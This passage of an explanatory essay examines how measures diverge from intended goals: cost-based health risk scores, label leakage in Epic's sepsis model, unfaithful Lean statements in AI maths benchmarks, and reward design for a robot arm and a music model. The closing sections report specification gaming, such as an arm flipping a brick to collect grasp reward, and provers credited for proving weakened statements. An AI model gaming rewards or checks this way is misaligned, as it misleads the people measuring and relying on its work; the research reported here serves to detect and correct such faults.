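Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

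When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health and the test measured health. The experiment still shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the gap without new inputs or a new kind of model.

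*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) later tested a measure called AEquity on the same three labels. It reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. Such a check could warn a developer early, but only if the data contain a better label to compare with cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of inputs instead. An input can help predict cost without revealing much about illness. For example, people who live far from a hospital may use less care than equally sick people who live nearby, so a model that learns to predict cost from distance would give them lower scores.

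### Two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that regularly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The study defined sepsis using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Accounts of Epic's own definition differ. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute says it is based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said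 in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used only billing codes, a definition he called "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful". In both accounts, the label depended on what staff did or billed for.

The standard measure for such models is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*, from the American Council on Science and Health, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

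Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, or roughly 6,900. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find each case.

Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. The gap between the scores may also partly reflect differences between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

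### Scoring well after the doctor has acted

The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so the model could raise a patient's score after treatment had started. Researchers call this *label leakage* because the input contains part of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

A very simple program could benefit from the same leak. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to every patient with an antibiotic order and 0 to everyone else. If doctors have ordered antibiotics for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 20% of the others, then

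AUROC = 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80

The first term counts pairs in which only the patient with sepsis has an order, and the second gives half credit for ties. Before any doctor acts, every patient has a score of 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. The program looks useful in a study of old records but gives doctors no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before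 the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before those criteria and any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes predictions made when the patient already had sepsis. The 0.62 is close to the 2021 result. Once the team removed predictions made after doctors had begun to act, the model did no better than chance. Among single types of order, blood cultures produced the biggest drop. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

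Some of the fall also occurred because a model has less information early in a hospital stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when treatment began and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied more on what doctors had done, but early prediction was hard for both models.

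The scoring method used each patient's highest score in the period, which may also have understated performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances for a high score, which could help explain the slightly below-chance result.

### Epic's replies and a second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In reply to the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The model could help patients even if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion, because an alert might bring a nurse to the bedside sooner.

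There is little evidence that sepsis alerts improve patients' outcomes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found one study, by Cull and colleagues, that suggested they do. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But Cull and colleagues identified sepsis patients by their billing codes. If the alerts made staff more likely to notice and code mild cases, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if nobody's treatment improved.

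Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order were counted. For the cases it caught, the median warning before doctors acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Most of its performance therefore did not depend on those orders, a clear improvement on the original.

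False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's alert setting. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

The scores also leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. Epic advises hospitals to ignore predictions made in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

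### When the label itself requires treatment

The label still depends on treatment even if predictions made after an order are excluded. Both 2026 studies used a definition called Sepsis-3, which Epic also uses to train the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified suspected infections by a culture order together with at least two doses of antibiotics. The patient also had to show signs of organ damage at about the same time.

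If the model correctly warns that a patient has sepsis, but the doctor dismisses the alert and never orders antibiotics, the record has no sepsis label and the warning counts as a false alarm. A patient with kidney damage from a drug who receives cultures and antibiotics as a precaution can count as a sepsis case, and a high score for that patient as a success. A warning could matter most for patients whose sepsis nobody treated, but Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes them.

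Alerts can also change the label. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may meet the definition of sepsis because of the model's prediction. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live and their hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second version on earlier patients in their own health system, then evaluated its predictions for 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis.

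| Definition | What the record must show | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture and antibiotics, with organ damage | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, from Medicare | Signs of inflammation, with organ damage | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the CDC | Culture and sustained antibiotics, with organ damage | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The predictions were the same in every row, but the number of sepsis cases more than doubled from the strictest definition to the broadest, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Much of the difference between two published scores could therefore come from the definition. The definitions also serve different purposes. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge the quality of hospital care, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

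Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version did not perform significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment. Their results support this for cultures and antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, perhaps because sepsis was more common among the patients who remained. A hospital that wants to know whether the model detects sepsis before its doctors do should therefore check each type of order separately.

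A warning that comes before the recorded onset of sepsis may still come later than a doctor would want. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset recorded under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, Dutta and colleagues' model gave its warnings a median of 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. If their patients resembled the eight cases, many of those warnings would have arrived after the clinicians wanted to begin treatment. However, clinicians who read a written case for a study may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

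## Formal theorems that say something other than the problem

A sepsis score depends partly on the definition of sepsis, because doctors can disagree about which patients had it. Tests of mathematical AI can have a similar problem, although mathematics seems to leave less room for disagreement. Many of these tests count a problem as solved when a computer accepts a proof written in a formal language. The computer checks step by step that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, but that theorem may not be the problem people wanted solved.

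### A statement, a proof and a checker

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. It dates from 2013 and reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck their work by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Most Lean users also use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. This is a statement:

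`theorem back_again (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n`

The part in brackets introduces *n* as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the claim comes after the colon. A benchmark usually stores the statement with a placeholder for the proof, which an AI system has to supply. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the proof establishes exactly the claim in the statement. Checking programs can have bugs, however. After a series of them came to light in 2026, Lean's developers built more independent checkers and worked on checkers that are themselves proved correct, as Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

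The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). A formal statement that means the same as the informal one is called a *faithful formalisation*. The target concept in these tests is usually whether a system can solve the problem as people wrote it, while the encoded concept is whether it can prove the statement in the file.

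### Subtraction that stops at zero

The sample statement above looks obviously true, but in Lean it is false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. When n is 0, the left side is therefore

0 − 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

and the right side is 0. No AI system can prove the statement, however good it is at mathematics. Someone could repair it by adding the condition that n is greater than 0, or by making n an integer, since 0 − 1 is then −1 as usual.

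A function in Lean has to return a value of its declared type for every input. No natural number equals 2 − 3, so Lean returns 0. For similar reasons, 2 / 0 = 0, and the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers. These conventions don't make Lean's logic unsound, because the theorems in Mathlib include the conditions they need. For example, the rule that (a / b) × b = a applies only when b is not 0. The conventions also save work, since nobody has to prove that a denominator is nonzero before writing a fraction. But they cause trouble when a person or a language model translates a problem by copying its familiar symbols.

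The type of a number also matters. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a large Google DeepMind-led collection of Lean statements, gives the example of 1 / 2 × 2. It equals 1 in the rational numbers but 0 in the natural numbers, where division rounds down.

Two problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in FormalMATH, a benchmark with 5,560 Lean problems, show how much such details can matter. The first defines M as all numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

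| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The elements of M are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N has all of these and also 1, so the claim is true. In Lean, N has neither 1 nor 2, so M contains N instead and the claim is false.

The second problem is about a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. For every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the requirement that n be positive. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The condition then requires 0 = 1, which no sequence can satisfy. Any claim about a sequence that cannot exist is *vacuously* true, so a system can prove the Lean theorem by pointing out the contradiction,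 without any number theory.

### The 2026 audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: FormalMATH, miniF2F (488 problems, mostly from competitions), ProofNet (371 from undergraduate textbooks), ProverBench (325) and CombiBench (100 in combinatorics). Other developers have copied and revised several of these, so the team checked 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in total.

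They wrote programs that look for risky patterns. When a statement divides by x, for instance, the program tries to prove from the statement's conditions that x is not zero, and flags the division only if it can't. Other programs search for numbers that disprove the theorem or for conditions that contradict each other.

The programs reported 4,833 findings. Most were warnings for a person to review, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. Many of these were harmless. Having a language model read the code around ProverBench's warnings cut the number of findings by 35%. For 398 findings, the programs also produced a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample. About half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench, which Lean accepts without proof and a system could simply cite.

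Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 would not give an error rate, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F and one statement can trigger several warnings. The programs also can't detect a statement that is valid mathematics but expresses a different problem.

The team sorted the faults by where they enter a benchmark:

| Source of the fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | The statement leaves out part of the problem or changes its meaning | An Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but one miniF2F version has only the inequality |
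| Acceptance of proofs | The test gives credit for a submission that does not prove the theorem | A file contains an axiom that states the answer |
| Upkeep and source material | Lean or its library changes, copies drift apart, or the original problem is wrong | A ProverBench problem has two variables the wrong way round in its printed solution |

These distinctions are useful because each fault needs a different repair. For example, careful translation won't fix a problem that was wrong in the textbook.

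Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true when the translator leaves out part of what the system has to prove. Leaving out a condition makes the problem harder, because the system has less to work with. One CombiBench problem has 997 points in the plane, with a red dot halfway between each pair, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red dots. The first Lean version was false because it did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red dot. The developers later corrected the statement.

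A missing condition can also be harmless. The audit lists a ProofNet exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, and describes that condition as essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

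### Impossible problems and easy ones

An unprovable statement lowers every system's score because it counts toward the total but can't be solved. To measure this effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. They then ran two provers, AI systems trained to write Lean proofs, on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The team chose these problems because they were broken, so the result doesn't show how much a whole benchmark's score would change.

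Weak statements raise scores. When the team tested provers on ProofNet and on a version in which people had repaired weakened statements, pass rates were lower on the repaired version. Developers who reward a prover for every accepted proof would also reward it for proving weak statements.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a system could prove 60 of them if every Lean statement were faithful. Eight of the statements are unprovable, including five whose faithful versions the system could have proved. Ten others are too weak, and the system proves all ten, although it could have proved only five of the faithful versions. It loses five points and gains five, so its score is still 60.

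A stronger system that could prove 85 faithful statements might lose seven points on the unprovable problems and gain only one on the weak ones, for a score of 79. The faults would then reduce the gap between the two systems from 25 points to 19, even though they leave the first system's score unchanged at 60.

### miniF2F as a competition

A prover that receives a ready-made Lean statement doesn't have to read the original problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested AI systems on the whole task, starting from the original competition problem as a contestant would. One model translated each problem into Lean. Human experts kept the first translation that compiled (Lean could read it without errors) and matched the problem's wording. A prover then tried to prove it, and the team compared the resulting theorem with the original problem.

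Earlier papers reported accuracies of about 97% for translation and 71% for proving. Multiplying these suggests that a combined system would solve about 69% of the problems, but one such system reached 34.8%, counting only the proofs that matched the original problems.

Part of the reason was miniF2F itself. The formal and informal statements differed for more than half of its problems, and 16 problems were unprovable. Many Lean statements were also much simpler than the problems they represented. The team corrected more than 300 Lean statements and released two new versions. The "simplified" version makes the wording and the Lean statement agree but often reveals the answer. The "competition" version restores the original contest wording, so a system may first have to find the answer or pick it from several choices.

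The table shows results on the test half of the benchmark for two provers that worked from the same translation model. The first score counts every proof Lean accepted. The second excludes proofs of theorems that were far simpler than the original problem.

| Version of miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, all proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, matching proofs | Goedel-V2-7B, all proofs | Goedel-V2-7B, matching proofs |
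|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 40.2% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Simplified | 63.5% | 60.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Competition | 55.7% | 52.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original version, more than a third of the proofs that Lean accepted from each prover were for theorems that the team considered far too simple. On the corrected versions, the two scores are within five points of each other. The provers had not changed, but the matching score rose because more of the theorems they proved now matched the intended problem. The team decided what counted as "far too simple", and a more lenient judge would have found smaller gaps.

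Published figures for translation accuracy were also too high, because researchers often use language models to judge the translations. An automated judge approved 97.5% of the Herald model's translations of the original test problems, while human experts approved 62.7%. The figures for Kimina's model were closer, at 98.4% and 90.6%.

*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) notes that people were still finding unprovable theorems in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release. They want benchmark creators to publish a formal proof of every statement. This would rule out unprovable statements, but not statements weaker than the intended problem, which can also be proved. A proof much shorter than expected could at least warn the creators that the statement is missing something.

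### Testing whether a translation is faithful

Many problems have no standard Lean version to compare a translation with, and two translations that look quite different can both be faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such cases. Several AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and a translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

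The team's own system, which could search for definitions and receive Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed the full test for only 57.7%. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test. A majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so most of the gap came from real translation errors.

In one of the 67, a Lean convention changes the meaning of the theorem. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. It assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the Lean version's conditions but does not contain the identity. The two language models gave this translation 6 and 10, and the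 three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

People can therefore disagree about whether a translation is faithful, as musicians disagree about chords. On a separate random sample of 59 translations, the automated test matched the majority of reviewers 91.5% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 75.9% to 91.1% of the time. The test rarely passed a bad translation but rejected some good ones.

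Showing the system Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the faithfulness test. A system that keeps editing until the errors disappear can produce a valid theorem statement that doesn't match the original problem.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, passed 83.3% for each. Two other AI systems reviewed the 54 rejected translations, classified only 4 as real errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. This review calls for caution because one of the reviewing systems was Claude Opus 5.5 and nobody reviewed the translations that had passed. But in nine cases where GPT-5.2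 had graded the two models' translations differently, Lean proved that they were equivalent, which does not depend on any reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a formula. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

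When f and m are both 10%, 79% of the rejections are real errors if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are if 1% of the translations are wrong. An imperfect judge can therefore be useful for a weak translator but raise mostly false alarms about a strong one.

Other developers try to prevent errors while they build a benchmark. In *CAM-Bench*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned textbook exercises in applied mathematics into 1,000 Lean problems. These exercises often rely on definitions or assumptions from earlier in the chapter, so the software first finds these and adds them to the problem. It then translates the problem piece by piece, and a language model compares each piece with the original. The software rejects repairs that make the problem easier by adding assumptions or weakening the conclusion. Language models do most of this reviewing, so errors they tend to miss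 could remain.

### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in papers and lectures, sometimes in more than one form. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion among Lean users, that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 in Lean "all by itself". Boris Alexeev had run Aristotle on a statement from Formal Conjectures.

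Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied within the hour. He wrote that before everyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was correct.

The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of several fixed bases, using each power of each base at most once. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked whether every large enough number can be written this way without the smallest powers, such as 1. Erdős repeated the question in two little-known problem collections in 1997 but allowed those powers, which makes it much easier.

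Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version. He described the proof as short and about as hard as a competition problem, and said it appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He thought few people had seriously tried the easier version in the 30 years it had been open. Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the problem in 1997, but Bloom called this pure speculation. He pointed out that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked at the time.

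Later accounts disagree about what was wrong with the Lean statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalisation because it was weaker than what Erdős intended, which nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes a smaller fault. The statement at first included an extra condition by mistake, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof also works for the corrected statement.

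Both accounts are consistent with what Aristotle proved, but they differ over which text the Lean statement should match. Apart from the unused condition, the statement matched what Erdős printed in 1997, but it did not match the 1996 problem. If Erdős did miswrite the problem, checking the Lean statement against the 1997 text could not have revealed the mistake without also comparing that text with the 1996 paper. In either case, a headline that an AI had solved Erdős problem 124 would have misled a reader who knew only the 1996 version.

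### How two collections guard their statements

Formal Conjectures has 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its developers define a misformalisation as a formal statement that does not capture the intended mathematics, and they have fixed 291 of them. In 252 cases, the problem was clearly stated in words, but the translator made a mistake. In 23, the source left out something that specialists take for granted, and in 16 the source itself was wrong or misreported.

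Some of the translation mistakes again came from details that a reader would hardly notice. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns a coefficient of 0 to every power above a polynomial's highest, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

People who know both Lean and the relevant area of mathematics must review every new statement. Contributors also add simple test theorems about their definitions. A test that a particular polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed that mistake at once. Tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection.

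The developers also regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the statements and their negations. When it succeeds, they read the result and most often find a misformalisation. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a warning, as it was with problem 124. This method can miss a wrong statement that is still hard to prove or disprove.

The developers still found 14 unfaithful statements when they audited 100 that they use to compare AI systems, and they describe 14% as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were unprovable and three were too weak. The unprovable ones limit any system's score to 96%, and the weak ones could add at most three points. Scores on this set range from 22.2% to 68.0%, so these faults could not explain the large differences between systems, though they could affect a close comparison.

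*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a smaller benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. When a problem had several versions, he chose the one that best represented it, usually the hardest. Choosing versions this way directly addresses the trouble with problem 124, but it relies on one expert's judgement.

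Erdős problem 741 shows why someone has to choose which meaning to formalize. The problem uses the word "density", which can have several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. Bloom's website marks the problem as solved, but a careful translator could have picked any of the three meanings for the formal statement.

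To solve a problem in the benchmark, a system must prove the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem is identical to the stored one. It also checks every definition that the statement uses, because a system could otherwise make a hard theorem trivial by redefining one of its terms. These checks detect changes to the stored statement but cannot show that it expresses the original problem faithfully.

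With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. Bloom has since written informal explanations of its solutions, including three more that it found in extra attempts. An expert who reads an argument in ordinary mathematical language has another chance to notice that it addresses the wrong problem.

### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

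On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by AI. Nobody could read all of it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and is closely connected to the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge did not have to write this in Lean himself, because Mathlib already had a statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a well-known result, which is good evidence that the definitions behave as mathematicians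 expect.

In words, Mathlib's statement is that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if zeta is zero at s, s is not 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the formula needs n + 1 to produce −2, −4, −6 and so on without also producing 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version has to return one, so the statement excludes that point.

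To check the statement, the communities first relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had carefully vetted Mathlib's version. Then, to make sure that Alpöge had proved that version and not a similar one, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. To check the proof, dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted it.

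A matching statement would mean little if someone had changed the definition of the zeta function behind it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by comparing the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official copies, byte for byte. He also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Other recent results have used formal statements that people wrote before the proofs existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit what the AI was able to prove. *Formal Conjectures* already included the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, when Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, and a Lean proof against that statement confirmed the counterexample. OpenAI also took its formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, from the collection.

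## Rewards computed from an encoded quantity

When developers use a score as a reward, a mismatch between the concept it encodes and the one they intend affects what the system learns to do. A Lean prover can earn rewards for proving statements that are too weak, and hospital software trained on cost learns to predict bills. A system that moves a robot or composes music tries many outputs and repeats those that score well, so it can find flaws in the scoring that nobody noticed when the score was only a test.

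### The brick that counted as lifted

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm never learned the full task, because random movements almost never stack anything. The team therefore added smaller rewards for the stages on the way:

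| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is in place on top of the second | 1 |

The fullest version also raised the reward gradually as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

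The grasp condition checks the brick's height, but the designers wanted to know whether the arm was holding the brick. They reasoned that the brick could only be 3 cm up if the arm held it. In one early version, the arm turned the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues blame a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face. Flipping the brick raised this face, so the program counted the brick as lifted.

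*Specification gaming* can give the impression that the reward grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna later explained in a comment on the article that the arm received a fixed reward once the face passed 3 cm. Placing the brick upside down on the other one would have been harder and earned the same grasping reward.

Stacking still yielded more reward than flipping. An arm that flips the brick by step 20 collects 0.25 at each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that stacks the bricks by step 60 collects 90 from stacking alone. But the arm has to discover stacking before it can learn from that reward, and flipping is much easier to discover by chance.

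The stacking test in the published reward requires a point near the centre of the first brick to lie inside a small box just above the second. Turning over a brick of height h raises its bottom face from 0 to h but leaves its centre at about h/2, so a reward based on the centre gives little incentive to flip it. The test still doesn't check which way up the brick is. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

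Popov and colleagues also trained an arm without the intermediate rewards. They started attempts at random points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the bricks nearly stacked. The arm then learned from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps. This method avoids having to define a grasp, but it needs a trained controller or a human demonstration to supply the starting points.

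### Music theory as a reward

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network that had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 MIDI songs. Its melodies wandered and often got stuck on one note. In *Sequence Tutor*, also known as RL Tuner, they turned rules from a composition textbook into rewards. A program can check each rule on the sequence of note symbols, for instance whether the melody stays in key, starts on the home note or repeats a short motif.

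The team did not regard the rules as a complete account of good melody, so they also rewarded notes that the original network considered likely. In the simplest version,

reward = log p + r/c

where p is the probability that the original network gives the note, r is the reward from the rules, and c controls how much the rules count. A note with a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6.

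Jaques and colleagues trained three versions with different learning methods and generated 100,000 melodies from each. The table shows two of the versions, and the third performed much like the Q-learning version.

| Measure | Original network | Q-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated stretches | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 28.7% |
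| Melodies that start on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 37.1% |
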